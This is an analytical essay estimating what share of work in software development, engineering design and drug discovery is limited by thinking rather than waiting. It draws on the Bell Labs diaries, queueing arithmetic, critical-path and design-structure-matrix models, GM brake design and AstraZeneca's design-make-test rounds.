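Much research money pays people to think, so the funding weight doesn't measure how world-bound a field is. Myers and Tham asked the professors how they would spend a hypothetical grant of between $100,000 and $2 million. Respondents answered "none", "some" or "a lot" for each of five categories, and Myers and Tham converted the answers into shares. Other people's salaries received the largest share, 34%. Equipment, data and supplies received 21%, travel and the professor's own salary 18% each, and training 8%.

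These shares are crude because the conversion counts "a lot" as exactly twice "some". But university accounts also suggest that wages are a large part of the cost of research. At the institutions in the survey, research funding averaged $470 million a year and the wage bill averaged $206 million, or 44% of the funding.

Suppose that a third of the 0.6 weight on funding is for the thinking of students and postdocs. If they think faster too, the total weight on thinking rises from 0.4 to 0.6. In Bertolotti and colleagues' formula, the gain from a thousandfold increase then rises from 16 times to 63 times. If thinking is instead a fixed share of the work, the maximum gain rises from 1.67 times to 2.5 times. Both new figures are probably too high, because students and postdocs also spend part of their paid time running experiments.

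## Software developers' diaries at Bell Labs

In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories collected software developers' records of when they were making progress on a project and when something was stopping them. The surveys of professors have no such record of waiting. The developers worked on a telephone switching system with more than 10 million lines of code (Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta, *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, 1994). About 3,000 software developers and 500 hardware developers worked on the system, adding new functions roughly every 15 months.

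The researchers wanted to shorten the calendar time it took to develop a feature, meaning a function that a customer would pay for. They thought of development as a network of queues, like a workshop where jobs pass from one machine to the next. Each developer handles one job at a time, and a job that needs someone else's help joins that person's queue. A feature's elapsed time is the total time it spends in the network, including time in queues.

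Bradac, Perry and Votta's *Prototyping A Process Monitoring Experiment* gives the example of a programmer who receives a new design to code. After two days he needs a description of some hardware, but the librarian who could send it is at a class, so he loses a day. The document arrives, and he works for another day before finding that it contradicts his notes. The hardware designer is willing to help but needs old circuit diagrams from the library, which delays the programmer two more days. He finishes four days later, having worked on the job for seven of the ten days it took.

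Perry and his co-authors call the time spent on actual work *race time*. In this example, elapsed time is 1.4 times race time. The programmer answered mail and caught up on his reading while he waited, so an observer making random visits might well have found him busy on all ten days.

### One engineer's thirty months

Before asking anyone to keep a diary, Bradac and colleagues used log books, personal diaries and project notebooks to reconstruct what the lead engineer of one feature had done over 30 months. The feature combined hardware and software, and the engineer was responsible for the software that starts up the hardware and finds faults in it. They gave each day a single label, for whatever had taken up most of it.

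| State | Share of weekdays (%) |
|---|---|
| Working | 19.6 |
| Writing documents | 8.2 |
| Redoing earlier work | 7.0 |
| Rewriting documents | 4.2 |
| Waiting for a review | 9.2 |
| Waiting for an expert | 3.1 |
| Waiting for the laboratory | 2.7 |
| Waiting for documents | 2.4 |
| Waiting for software | 1.9 |
| Waiting for hardware | 1.0 |
| Waiting, other | 40.7 |

The engineer worked on the feature on 39% of weekdays and was in a waiting state on the other 61%. Two thirds of the waiting was classed as "other", and much of that was not waiting. Bradac and colleagues found that it included large blocks of training, leave and other assignments, which they gave their own categories in the later study. The engineer had no task on the feature on 16.3% of weekdays, because managers kept some people free to deal with unexpected requests from customers. Those days presumably also make up a large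 part of "other".

The share of time limited by thinking depends on how the "other" category is treated and on whose thinking is counted. Excluding "other" entirely is an extreme case, since some of that time may have been real waiting.

| Counted as thought-bound | With "other" kept as waiting | With "other" left out |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own work, except testing | 33% | 56% |
| All the engineer's own work | 39% | 66% |
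| The same, plus waits for reviews, experts and documents | 54% | 91% |

There is a good case for excluding leave and training even when estimating calendar time, because a feature that took three months instead of 30 would overlap with far fewer holidays. Other assignments are harder to classify, because faster thinking would shorten them too if they consisted of thinking.

The figures in the top row are too low, because part of testing is thinking. The 91% is too high, because some of the waits for documents were probably like the programmer's wait for the librarian, in which the document already existed and only had to be delivered. On the other hand, the 91% excludes the engineer's waits for software, which may have been waits for someone else to write it.

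These percentages come closest to a critical-path share, but they measure that share only if the engineer's component always held up the feature. Bradac and colleagues warned that if the hardware dominated the schedule, reducing waits in the software work would not bring the finishing date forward as intended. They also warned that they had studied one case, reconstructed from memory aids, and that some labels might be wrong.

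Waiting took up 71% of the days on requirements and 73% of those on high-level testing, when developers check whether the whole feature works. It took up only a third of the days on coding and detailed design. Bradac and colleagues concluded that waiting was most common at the beginning and end of development, and that reviews were an especially frequent cause. During one early stretch, the engineer waited four to seven days in a row for reviews.

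Rainer (2003), in *A secondary analyses of Bradac et al.'s prototype process-monitoring experiment*, counted again the days in two stretches of about 76 days each for which Bradac and colleagues had published daily charts. The engineer was working on 28% of the days in the early stretch and 66% of those in the later one. Rainer therefore doubted that waiting was common at the end, and cautioned against describing the project as 60% waiting and 40% working. In the later stretch the engineer spent no days waiting for reviews but 21 days redoing earlier work, compared with one day of rework in the early stretch. Rainer suggests that managers may have skipped reviews as the deadline approached. It isn't clear exactly when in the 30 months either stretch fell.

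### Slow reviewers or busy reviewers

The difference between 66% and 91% has a large effect on the possible speedup. If the engineer's own thinking took no time and everything else stayed the same, the work recorded in the diary would go 2.9 times as fast. If reviewers, experts and the people supplying documents also responded instantly, it would go 10.6 times as fast. An AI tool that only the engineer uses could at best achieve the 2.9-fold speedup.

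But a code reviewer, like a journal referee, may leave the work unopened for days and then spend only an hour or two on it. If reviewers delay because their calendars are full, speeding up the reading alone would save little time, and the 91% would be far too high.

Later research at Lucent Technologies, which took over Bell Labs from AT&T in 1996, supports the idea that scheduling causes much of the delay. *Understanding the Effects of Developer Activities on Inspection Interval* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1997) analysed 88 code inspections, in which colleagues look for defects in a program and then usually meet to discuss them. The length of the code had no significant effect on how long an inspection took, which would be surprising if slow reading were the main cause. Inspections took longer to reach the meeting when at least one reviewer came from outside the team, probably because outsiders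 were harder to schedule. After the meeting, programmers took longer to repair their code when they had other inspections and repairs pending.

Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that most inspections took about two weeks to reach the meeting. When one pair of reviewers had to finish before a second pair could start, it took about four weeks, and the researchers traced the delay to scheduling the second inspection. However, reviewers who had more work pending on the project did not cause significantly longer delays. The statistical models also explained only about a third of the variation, so other causes may have contributed.

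If a reviewer's calendar is full of other thinking, though, faster thinking would help to empty it. Suppose that a reviewer is busy 90% of the time with jobs that take two hours on average. In the simplest model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a new job is

wait = *b*/(1 − *b*) × average length of a job

where *b* is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. The wait is therefore nine times two hours, or 18 working hours. If the reviewer becomes twice as fast and gets no extra work, *b* falls to 0.45 and jobs take one hour, so the wait falls to 49 minutes. Doubling the reviewer's speed has made the wait 22 times shorter.

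That large gain depends on the reviewer having more free time. If managers assign twice as many jobs, keeping the reviewer as busy as before, the wait only falls to nine hours. The model also leaves out meetings, which can't start until several people are free. Still, it shows why a full calendar doesn't make a delay world-bound. If everyone thought faster and took on no more work, waits for busy people could shrink by a larger proportion than the time spent thinking. If only the engineer thought faster, the wait for the reviewer would stay at 18 hours.

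### Busy developers and idle projects

For the main study, 13 people from four departments kept a daily diary for a year, accounting for their time in hourly blocks. For each block they recorded whether they were working on a particular project and, if not, whether they were waiting for something, had moved to a higher-priority project or had chosen to do something else.

Perry and colleagues found that elapsed time was about 2.5 times race time, the time developers spent working on a given project, so they were working on it only 40% of the time. They spent about a fifth of that working time fixing problems in earlier work. This rework took up about 8% of elapsed time, and better thinking might have saved some of it.

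The 40% is close to the 39% from the reconstructed diary, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 39% excludes weekends, while the 40% counts them as time not worked. *Understanding Software Development Processes, Organizations, and Technologies*, a longer account of the main study, explains that weekends were counted because developers often did work on them. If weekends made up two sevenths of the recorded time and nobody worked on them, the developers would have been working on the project for 56% of the time on weekdays. The true weekday figure is probably between 40% and 56%.

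Developers were busy for most of the remaining time. The largest part of it went to other projects, as most of the developers were working on two at once. A developer who spends 40% of their time on each of two projects and the other 20% on training, leave and waiting is busy nearly all the time, but their part of each project makes no progress for 60% of the time. Perry and colleagues suggest that developers switched projects partly to avoid being idle when one was blocked.

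Time that a project spends waiting for its own developer shouldn't count as world-bound. Suppose a developer has two projects that each need 20 days of thinking, and alternates between them daily. The projects finish on days 39 and 40, and each has stood still for about half of that time. If the developer thought twice as fast, both would finish by day 20, because the time each project spent waiting for the other would halve too. If we counted that waiting as world-bound, we would conclude that thinking makes up 50% of each project's elapsed time, and that thinking twice as fast would make the projects only 1.33 times as fast.

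This means 40% is probably too low an estimate of how much time faster thinking could remove, at least if the developer thinks faster on every project. Some of the delay could also be removed without faster thinking. If the same developer did one project at a time, the first would be ready on day 20 instead of day 39, and the second would still be ready on day 40. But a developer with only one project has nothing useful to do when it is blocked, so a manager may have to trade off quick delivery against good use of the developer's time.

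In *Waiting in software projects*, Rainer tried to measure how much whole projects waited, instead of individual people. He counted how often the minutes of regular status meetings for two projects at IBM in England reported that one group, such as design or testing, was waiting for another. These reports were more frequent during the planned testing period than during design and coding, whereas the Bell Labs engineer seemed to wait less later on. However, a report can describe a delay of a day or a month, and managers may report more problems when a deadline is close, so the minutes can't show how much time the projects lost.

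### How accurate the diaries were

To check the diaries, a researcher followed seven developers for five full days each. Five of the seven were keeping diaries. Each developer chose two of the days, and the researcher turned up unannounced on the other three.

A diary could leave out much of what a developer did. In one comparison, which Perry and colleagues call typical, the developer's only entry from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. was "Working high-level design". The observer's notes end at 5:05 p.m. and contain 13 entries, including lunch, administration, reading a company survey and answering questions about other matters. The developer spent only about five hours on high-level design.

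Perry and colleagues concluded that the diaries were accurate enough for large blocks of time, which seems right for finding out which project someone was on that day. But if every ten hours of reported work contained only five hours of work on the task, true race time would be about 20% of elapsed time, not 40%. Some of the other five hours would still be spent thinking, for example to answer a colleague's question about a document.

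The diaries were especially poor at recording short conversations. On average, the observer saw 75 minutes a day of unplanned contact with other people, or about 13% of a nine-and-a-half-hour working day. About two thirds of these contacts lasted less than five minutes. A developer typically dealt with seven different people a day, and about twice as many when changing existing code. Most of the extra contacts were requests for permission to change someone else's code, made by developers who already knew how to solve the problem.

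With computer logs, developers don't have to remember such details. *The Work Life of Developers* (2017) monitored the computers of 20 professional developers at four companies for an average of 11 working days each, and also found that they often switched between many activities. But such software misses silent thinking, as the observers of the chemists did in 1957.

### Interruptions

In *The Time Famine*, Perlow (1999) looked more closely at how interruptions affect a team of software engineers. The team had nine months to develop a colour laser printer at a company that usually took three years or more. Twelve engineers wore watches that beeped every hour, and at each beep they wrote down what they had done since the last one. Over 35 days, they spent close to 60% of their time working alone and just over 30% interacting with others about work. If both count as thinking, the effort share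 is about 90%, although working alone included debugging on machines in the laboratory.

The engineers had plenty of time alone, but three quarters of the uninterrupted stretches lasted an hour or less. An engineer called Andy worked more than 12 hours one day, and his only long stretch of individual work, about three and a half hours, came after 4:50 p.m. The engineers rated 96% of their interactions as helpful to someone but only 10% as urgent, so most could have waited.

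Perlow and the engineers then tried banning interruptions on three mornings a week. In the first trial, 59% of the group rated their productivity as above average, and in a later repeat 65% did. The group had 17 members, so the increase was one person. The printer launched on time, only the second product in the division's history to do so, and the division's vice president credited the experiment. The experiment had no comparison group and relied on the engineers' ratings of themselves. The engineers soon went back to their old habits, and when managers tried the ban again for the next product, nobody kept to it.

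Quiet mornings protect one person's thinking but make someone else wait. At first, some engineers got stuck during quiet time because they needed a colleague's help, but they later learned to ask for it in advance. Faster thinking might ease this trade-off, since questions would take less time to answer, but an engineer who thought ten times as fast might also need help ten times as often. If only one engineer sped up, their colleagues would become the bottleneck sooner.

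### A developer's week in 2024

In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked software developers at Microsoft how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities during their last five working days, and how they would divide an ideal week. They invited 6,000 developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024, and 484 (8%) completed the survey.

| Activity | Actual week | Ideal week |
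|---|---|---|
| Communication and meetings | About 12% | Less |
| Coding new features | About 11% | About 20% |
| Debugging | About 9% | Less |
| Designing new systems | About 6% | About 15% |
| Reviewing code | About 5% | More |

Coding took up roughly half of the hours in the Bell Labs diaries, where most of the developers were in the coding phase of their projects. Kumar and colleagues found a lower share, but they counted debugging, writing tests and restructuring old code separately, and they ran their survey during a company-wide push on security. Developers also varied widely. The difference therefore doesn't mean that developers had almost stopped coding by 2024. Since the survey predates AI agents that can write whole features, developers probably now spend less of their week writing code by hand.

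The change in what the researchers counted is clearer, since none of the 16 activities is waiting. Almost all of them involve reading, writing, deciding or talking, so the effort share would be close to 100%. One partial exception is setting up a development environment, because software has to install before the developer can start. Developers who spent more time on setup than they wanted tended to rate their week as less productive, and setup was the second most common task that developers wanted to automate, after documentation.

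Developers' wishes are a poor guide to what delays a project. They wanted to spend less time in meetings and more time coding, but the Bell Labs engineer waited least during coding and detailed design. If the same is true today, AI coding tools speed up the part of a project with the least waiting.

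## Engineering projects as networks of dependent tasks

The Bell Labs diaries show when one developer was stuck, but not whether the whole feature finished later as a result. To find that out, an investigator needs a map of which tasks depend on which others. Engineers have drawn such maps since the late 1950s, when the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the *critical path method* (CPM) to schedule the building and maintenance of chemical plants. In the same period, the US Navy and its contractors developed a similar method, the program evaluation and review technique (PERT), for the Polaris missile.

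In both methods, planners list the tasks, how long each one takes and which others must finish before it can start. *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (Smith and Eppinger, 1995) uses the design of a camera as an example. The table below follows that plan, but its durations are invented and it treats the body, shutter, viewfinder and film mechanism as a single task.

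| Task | Weeks | Earliest start and finish (week) | Latest start and finish (week) | Slack (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set specifications | 2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0 |
| Design the concept | 3 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 0 |
| Design the body and mechanisms | 10 | 5–15 | 5–15 | 0 |
| Design the lens optics | 5 | 5–10 | 7–12 | 2 |
| Design the lens housing | 3 | 10–13 | 12–15 | 2 |

The *forward pass* gives the earliest dates. Each task starts as soon as all the tasks it depends on have finished, and the whole design is ready in week 15. The *backward pass* works back from week 15 to give the latest dates that still let the project finish on time. A task's *slack* is the difference between its earliest and latest dates, and the tasks with no slack form the critical path. The two lens tasks share their two weeks of slack, so if the optics finish two weeks late, the housing has none left.

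### Why the planned finish date is too early

PERT planners estimate an optimistic (*o*), a most likely (*m*) and a pessimistic (*p*) duration for each task. They usually calculate the average as (*o* + 4*m* + *p*)/6. If the camera body will most likely take nine weeks but could take as few as seven or as many as 17, the formula gives an average of 10 weeks.

Even if these averages are right, adding them along the longest path gives a finish date that is too early. Suppose a designer and a machine shop each work on a different part of a device, and each is equally likely to take 8 or 12 weeks. Each takes 10 weeks on average, so the plan has both parts ready in week 10. But both finish in 8 weeks only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, at least one takes 12 weeks, so the average wait for both parts is 11 weeks. With ten such parts, the average wait would be almost exactly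 12 weeks.

Estimates of the removable share can be wrong for the same reason. Instant design would cut the average project time from 11 weeks to 10, because the project would no longer wait for the designer when the designer is slow and the shop is quick. The removable share is therefore 9%. The plan implies that it is zero, because the planned paths are tied at 10 weeks.

### Tasks that need each other's results

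A critical path exists only if planners can order the tasks so that each depends only on earlier ones. In design work they often can't, because some tasks depend on each other. For example, the shape of a camera's body depends on the film mechanism inside it, and the film mechanism has to fit the body. PERT planners can hide this problem by merging such tasks into one, as in the table above, but they then have to guess how long the merged task will take.

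The *design structure matrix* (DSM), which Donald Steward described in 1981, shows these mutual dependencies. *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development* (Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues, 1993) explains how it works. Each task has one row and one column. A mark in the shutter's row and the camera body's column means that the shutter's designer needs information about the body. A task's row shows every task it needs information from, and its column shows every task that uses its results.

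The planner lists the tasks in the order in which the team will do them. A mark below the diagonal then refers to an earlier task, whose results are already available, and a mark above it refers to a later task, whose results don't exist yet. The planner, usually with a computer's help, reorders the rows and columns together to move marks below the diagonal. If no order puts every mark there, the marks left above the diagonal identify blocks of tasks that depend on one another. In a 12-task example by Eppinger and colleagues, reordering leaves one block of four tasks and one of three, and the team can do the other five without returning to them.

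To start on a block, designers have to guess a missing piece of information, do the work and later redo any work that a wrong guess affected. Steward called the choice of what to guess *tearing*. A good choice is information that designers can predict well or that has little effect on the next task.

Engineers have drawn these matrices for very complicated products. *Description of a Turbofan Engine Product Development Process* (Hague, 2000) uses one to map how the design parameters of an airliner's engines depend on each other.

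### How much work the loops add

A mark shows that one task needs another's results, but not how much work a change would cause. Smith and Eppinger therefore replace the marks with numbers. Suppose two tasks depend on each other, and the team starts both at once by guessing the results each needs from the other. Each full pass through the first task forces the team to redo 40% of the second, and each full pass through the second forces it to redo half of the first.

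| Round | Work on first task | Work on second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All later rounds | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.875 | 1.75 |

The totals also follow from two equations. If *x* is the total work on the first task and *y* the total on the second, both measured in first passes, then *x* = 1 + 0.5*y* and *y* = 1 + 0.4*x*. Solving them gives *x* = 1.875 and *y* = 1.75.

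The work shrinks from round to round because 0.5 × 0.4 is less than 1. If each pass through either task forced a complete repeat of the other, the work would never end. Smith and Eppinger interpret this to mean that the project has no technically feasible solution or that its designers refuse to compromise.

For a larger block, the fractions form a matrix *A*, and the totals are (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*u*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *u* is a column of ones. In the camera example, each of the four tasks in the block needs 2.4 to 3.8 times as much work as its first pass.

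Rework can raise or lower the removable share. Suppose the first task is designing a part, which takes four weeks, and the second is making a prototype, which takes a machine shop eight weeks. The fractions are the same as before.

| How the team works | Weeks of design | Weeks of making | Elapsed weeks | Elapsed weeks with instant design | Removable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no rework | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 33% |
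| Taking turns, with rework | 6.5 | 10 | 16.5 | 10 | 39% |
| Both at once, with rework | 7.5 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0% |

When the designer and the shop take turns, the first version of the design is finished before any prototype exists, so it can't cause prototype rework. The total work is therefore less than in the two-task calculation, at 1.625 passes of design and 1.25 of making. The removable share rises from 33% to 39% because design needs proportionally more rework than the prototype does.

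If the shop instead starts on day one, perhaps by adapting last year's part, the device is ready 2.5 weeks sooner than if the designers and the shop took turns. But the shop now finishes last in every round, so faster design would save no time under this plan. If design were instant, the shop would instead wait for the finished drawings, and the project would take 10 weeks rather than 14, a saving of 29%.

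Real prototypes are often slower to change than this calculation assumes. Moving one hole on a drawing takes minutes, but the shop may have to remake the whole part. Suppose the team needs three complete prototypes, with four weeks of design before the first and two before each of the others. The project then takes 32 weeks, eight of them for design, and the removable share falls to 25%.

### Brake design at General Motors

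Smith and Eppinger applied the rework calculation to the design of car brakes at General Motors, which helped fund the research. They spent several months there reading internal documents and interviewing engineers and managers. An earlier study by Thomas Black had identified more than 100 design parameters, such as the diameter of the rotor (the disc that the brakes grip), and recorded which ones engineers needed to know to set others. According to Eppinger and colleagues, engineers could set about a third of them more or less in sequence, starting from the customer's requirements. The difficult part was a block in the middle, from which Smith and Eppinger analysed 28 parameters.

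The researchers asked the engineers why they needed each piece of information and how much it mattered. They then gave strong dependencies a value of 0.5, medium ones 0.25 and weak ones 0.05. With these values, the total work on an average parameter is 2.7 times the work of the first pass. Two groups of parameters account for most of the rework.

| Parameter | Group | Total work (first pass = 1) |
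|---|---|---|
| Vehicle deceleration rate | Stopping distance | 7.2 |
| Pedal force required | Stopping distance | 5.9 |
| Rotor width | Heating and cooling | 3.4 |
| Rotor cooling coefficient | Heating and cooling | 3.4 |
| Front splash shield geometry | Heating and cooling | 3.2 |
| Temperature at components | Heating and cooling | 3.0 |

The stopping-distance parameters needed the most rework, but they no longer had much effect on the schedule because General Motors had a computer simulation that predicted stopping performance well. Engineers could repeat the calculation many times quickly. They had few such tools for heating and cooling, so they had to run slow tests in the laboratory or on the road. If one pass through the stopping calculation took a day and one temperature test took four weeks, the deceleration rate would take about seven days in total and the component temperature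 12 weeks.

This matches what the engineers believed before the study. They blamed their repeated redesigns on noise, pulsation and wear, all of which Smith and Eppinger link to the heating and cooling group.

Smith and Eppinger had no data on how long each task took, so nobody can calculate a thought-bound share from this case. The case does show that the share can change without anyone thinking faster. After the study, the brake group started a substantial research effort to build better mathematical models of brake temperatures. A good model would let engineers replace some tests with calculations, which would make a world-bound loop thought-bound and probably much shorter.

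The amounts of rework are less reliable than the grouping, because Smith and Eppinger assigned the values behind them instead of counting actual redesigns. They found that raising the value for a strong dependency from 0.5 to 0.6 would not significantly change the groups, but the amount of work is much more sensitive. In the camera example, raising every value by a fifth increases the total work in the block by 71%, and lowering them all by a fifth reduces it by 29%. Designers who guess better at the start, and so have less to redo, could save a lot of time even if they worked no faster.

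### Removing a dependency

Eppinger and colleagues also compared two companies that were developing nearly identical instrument clusters for General Motors. At one company, designers treated the casing, wiring and optics as so closely connected that they had to settle all three together before making a prototype. This took five to ten rounds of negotiation and up to six months. The other company left the wiring out of the first round and accepted a prototype with untidy wires inside. Its casing and optical designers needed only two rounds, which took a few weeks.

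The second company also had the better product. Eppinger and colleagues think this was partly because its engineers could easily revise the wiring before the second prototype, whereas the first company had already paid for tooling. The companies may have differed in other ways, so the wiring decision may not explain the whole difference.

The first company spent months negotiating, which was mostly thinking and talking, so an investigator would probably have classified that time as limited by thinking. But the company might have avoided most of it by deciding to do the wiring later.

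### Following the job instead of the engineer

Dependency maps usually contain estimates of how long tasks will take. In *value-stream mapping*, which began in manufacturing, a team follows one product through an organisation to find out when anyone is working on it and which steps are useful. The Lean Aerospace Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sponsored by the US Air Force and aerospace companies, adapted the method to engineering, where the product is information, such as a design package or a change to a drawing.

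The *Product Development Value Stream Mapping (PDVSM) Manual* (McManus, 2005) gives two sets of figures from the initiative's workshops. One study, presented by Marvin Young in January 2000, tracked engineering jobs instead of engineers and found that nobody was working on the jobs 62% of the time. In a workshop in the summer of 1999, engineers judged that 31% of their charged hours added value directly, 29% went to necessary support such as setting up, and 40% were pure waste. McManus does not say how many jobs or engineers these figures are based on.

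The figures also come from different kinds of evidence. Murman's lecture slides (2008) attribute the figures on engineers' hours to a workshop opinion survey and the 62% to a detailed study at a member company. They also describe the 62% differently, as the share of tasks idle at any given time. That can differ from the average share of time a job is idle, because a long job that is mostly idle is included in more daily counts than a short one.

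McManus multiplied the two sets of figures. If jobs are active 38% of the time and 31% of active work adds value, then useful work takes up 12% of a job's elapsed time. Adding the wasted active time to the idle time gives 77% "pure waste". McManus warns in an endnote that the combination is notional and "not strictly valid", because the figures come from separate studies. *Value Stream Mapping and Earned Value Management*, a 2005 thesis by Ryan Whitaker, presents the 77% in its abstract as a fact about a typical aerospace work package, without the warning.

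Other evidence that McManus cites makes a large amount of idle time plausible. Companies found that jobs were idle 75–90% of the time in processes they had chosen to improve, though they picked those processes because they were bottlenecks. In a training game that imitates an engineering office, jobs were idle more than half the time because of queues alone. The 38% active time is also close to the 40% in the Bell Labs diaries.

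Useless work can still consist of thinking, so the 12% isn't a thought-bound share. McManus cites an estimate from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, that people type the critical numbers in a design into computers an average of 15 times. Most of that typing is presumably waste, but faster workers would still finish it sooner.

The share judged useful also depends on how finely the investigator divides the work. Tyson Browning, whom McManus quotes, points out that every useful activity contains some wasteful parts when examined closely. If the investigator kept dividing, the only thing still counted as useful would be the "final output materializing out of thin air".

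If all the active work is thinking and the idle time stays the same, instant thinking would cut the jobs' total duration by 38%, making them go 1.6 times as fast. The true speedup could be much higher, because many of the jobs were waiting for engineers who were busy with other thinking, as in the queues between developers at Bell Labs.

*Development of a Process for Continuous Creation of Lean Value in Product Development Organizations* (Kato, 2005) examines why information waited in three projects, involving 17 engineers, at two companies in Japan. Many of the causes were demands on people's attention, such as interruptions, more urgent tasks on other projects, unanswered questions and unavailable colleagues. Others were partly or wholly physical, such as testing and limited access to tools, circuit boards or test systems. Information also waited because of days off, which faster thinking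 wouldn't have shortened.

Waiting can also create work, because information can go out of date when the market or the requirements change or when engineers run into technical difficulties. In a project with high market and technical risks, Kato found that information left waiting went out of date at a rate of 6% a month. If that rate compounds, 31% of the information would be out of date after six months. A team that worked faster would then save time on the original work and also have less of it to redo.

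Some companies have cut waiting time without speeding up anyone's thinking. McManus describes a company that rearranged its process for releasing engineering drawings so that each drawing moved straight from one step to the next. The company cut signatures by 63% but kept all the significant engineering and checking steps. The average release time fell sharply, and the share of released drawings needing rework fell from 66% to less than 3%. Engineers charged only slightly fewer hours, so nearly all of the reduction in release time must have come from less waiting.

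A manager can also speed up one urgent job by giving it priority at every task, but McManus warns that this stops working with even two such jobs, because they queue for the slowest task. A quick result on one prioritised project is therefore poor evidence of how much time the others could save.

### Where the maps go wrong

Many maps of engineering projects show how people are supposed to work. To map the design of an engine component at General Motors, Eppinger and colleagues began with the company's process diagrams, which listed 34 tasks in a documented order. McManus found that such documents in aerospace are often out of date and that engineers follow them only loosely. For the brake matrix, the researchers asked engineers directly, but Eppinger and colleagues say the matrix left out some of the most important redesign loops, in which managers had to decide what to do when the team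 couldn't meet a design constraint or needed more time or money.

A dependency marked on a map doesn't always mean that people have to wait. Eppinger and colleagues distinguish information a team needs to begin a task, information it needs only to finish, and information it uses only to check that the results are compatible. An investigator who treats all three as reasons to wait will overestimate the length of the critical path. Engineers also start tasks early by guessing at missing information, as the machine shop did in the prototype example, and their plan may not show that they did so.

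Estimated durations can be misleading too, because engineers who expect blame for finishing late have a reason to quote a time they can nearly always meet, so their estimates include some slack. Suppose a designer needs four weeks but says six, while the machine shop correctly says eight. With one pass and no rework, the map gives a thought-bound share of 43% instead of the true 33%. Padding by the shop would make the share too low. Comparing planned with actual durations may not reveal the padding, because a designer who finishes in four weeks may spend the other two on improvements.

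The rework calculation assumes that the fractions stay the same throughout a project. Kato found that an instance of rework took longer near the end of a project than at the beginning. If the late rework involves rebuilding hardware, a calculation based on early rounds will overstate the thought-bound share.

Better records would solve some of these problems. Wang's 2026 proposal to keep timestamps and dependencies for every task in chip design would replace planned dates with actual ones and show how long each result sat unused. But someone would still have to find out which dependencies were necessary. At the slower instrument company, accurate records would have shown that the wiring designers took part in every round, but not that the first prototype could have been built without them.

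## Rounds of making and testing in drug design

Redesign loops like those in the General Motors brake project take up most of the schedule in drug design. Medicinal chemists start with a molecule that has some of the effect they want and change its structure until it is potent, safe and able to reach the right part of the body. They can't calculate all these properties reliably, so they have to make molecules and measure them.

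*Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the *design-make-test-analyse round* as the drug company AstraZeneca uses it. Chemists choose a set of molecules, synthesise them, measure them in laboratory tests called *assays*, and use the results to decide what to make next. They repeat this until the company picks a *candidate*, the molecule it will prepare for trials in people.

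If each set of molecules depends on the results of the last, every round adds to the programme's serial depth and to its length.

### How long a round takes

A round can take four to six weeks at AstraZeneca, according to Bio-IT World's *Building a Tech-Enabled Drug Discovery Pipeline at AstraZeneca* (2022). Ryu's *Toward Accelerating the Entire Design–Make–Test Cycle with AI* divides a typical five-week round into four steps.

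| Step | Days | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | Chemists choose molecules, with help from calculations |
| Make | 21 | They synthesise, purify and check them |
| Test | 10 | Laboratories run the assays |
| Learn | 2 | The team reviews the data and plans the next round |

Thinking takes four of the 35 days, or 11%. Each step starts only when the previous one ends, so 11% is both the critical-path share and the removable share. With instant thinking, a round would take 31 days, and the programme would go 1.13 times as fast. Ryu chose these durations to represent the industry and did not time a particular project. For antibodies, which living cells have to produce, Ryu puts a round at 8–16 weeks. Four days of thinking would then be 4–7% of a round.

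The 21 days of making probably also include some thinking. According to *Query Matters*, a new molecule takes about six reaction steps on average. At one day per step, the reactions would take six days, though *Query Matters* calls that a significant underestimate when chemists have to find a route or adjust the conditions. The remaining time presumably goes to slower reactions, purification, waiting for materials and working out why a reaction failed. Ryu's figures don't show how long each of these takes.

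Some of the time could be avoided without faster reactions or thinking. In the late 2000s, AstraZeneca's chemists used Lean Sigma, a method from manufacturing for removing delays and defects, to sharply reduce the time for synthesis, analysis and purification. Loynes describes how the company's purification service used Lean Sigma to cut turnaround times and costs.

AstraZeneca has published much more detail about testing. *A Fully Integrated Assay Panel for Early Drug Metabolism and Pharmacokinetics Profiling* (Wernevik, Bergström and colleagues, 2020) describes five assays that the company runs every week on all the molecules it synthesises. The assays measure properties such as how well a molecule dissolves and how quickly liver cells break it down.

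Staff collect samples during the week and order the test plates on Friday morning. Over the weekend, instruments determine how to detect each molecule. The assays follow, and the company publishes the results between Tuesday and Thursday. A molecule that arrives at a random time waits 3.5 days on average for the next Friday, then another four to six days for its results. The assays take only one or two of these 7.5–9.5 days, and the exposure to liver material lasts only half an hour in one assay and two hours in another.

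Molecules from other sites also have to travel to the laboratory in Gothenburg, which takes up to two days from Britain and three from the United States. The company aims to deliver results within ten days of a sample becoming available at any of its storage sites, which matches Ryu's figure for testing. Most of those ten days therefore go to transport and the weekly timetable.

A weekly timetable can also cancel out the benefit of faster thinking. Suppose a team takes exactly four weeks from one Friday order to the next. If instant thinking gets its molecules ready two days early, the team still has to wait for the same Friday to order. But if the team had been missing the deadline by a day, being ready two days earlier would let it order a week sooner.

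The laboratory could run the assays more often, but batching saves instrument time. It tests 150–300 molecules a week and measures up to 13 of them in a single sample.

Chemists can also shorten rounds by skipping purification and testing the raw reaction mixture. An expert interviewed in Biocompare's *How Direct-to-Biology Is Accelerating Drug Discovery* says that 48 molecules usually take two to four weeks from synthesis to assay results, but can take less than two with this method. The method works only if leftover solvents and catalysts do not interfere with the assay.

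### How many rounds a programme takes

Sources are vaguer about the number of rounds. *Augmenting DMTA using predictive AI modelling at AstraZeneca* (2024) says chemists often need many rounds. *Digital Alchemy*, a review of AI in drug discovery, says traditional methods can take dozens of rounds over several months. Even 24 five-week rounds done one after another would take 120 weeks, so these rounds must be shorter or overlap.

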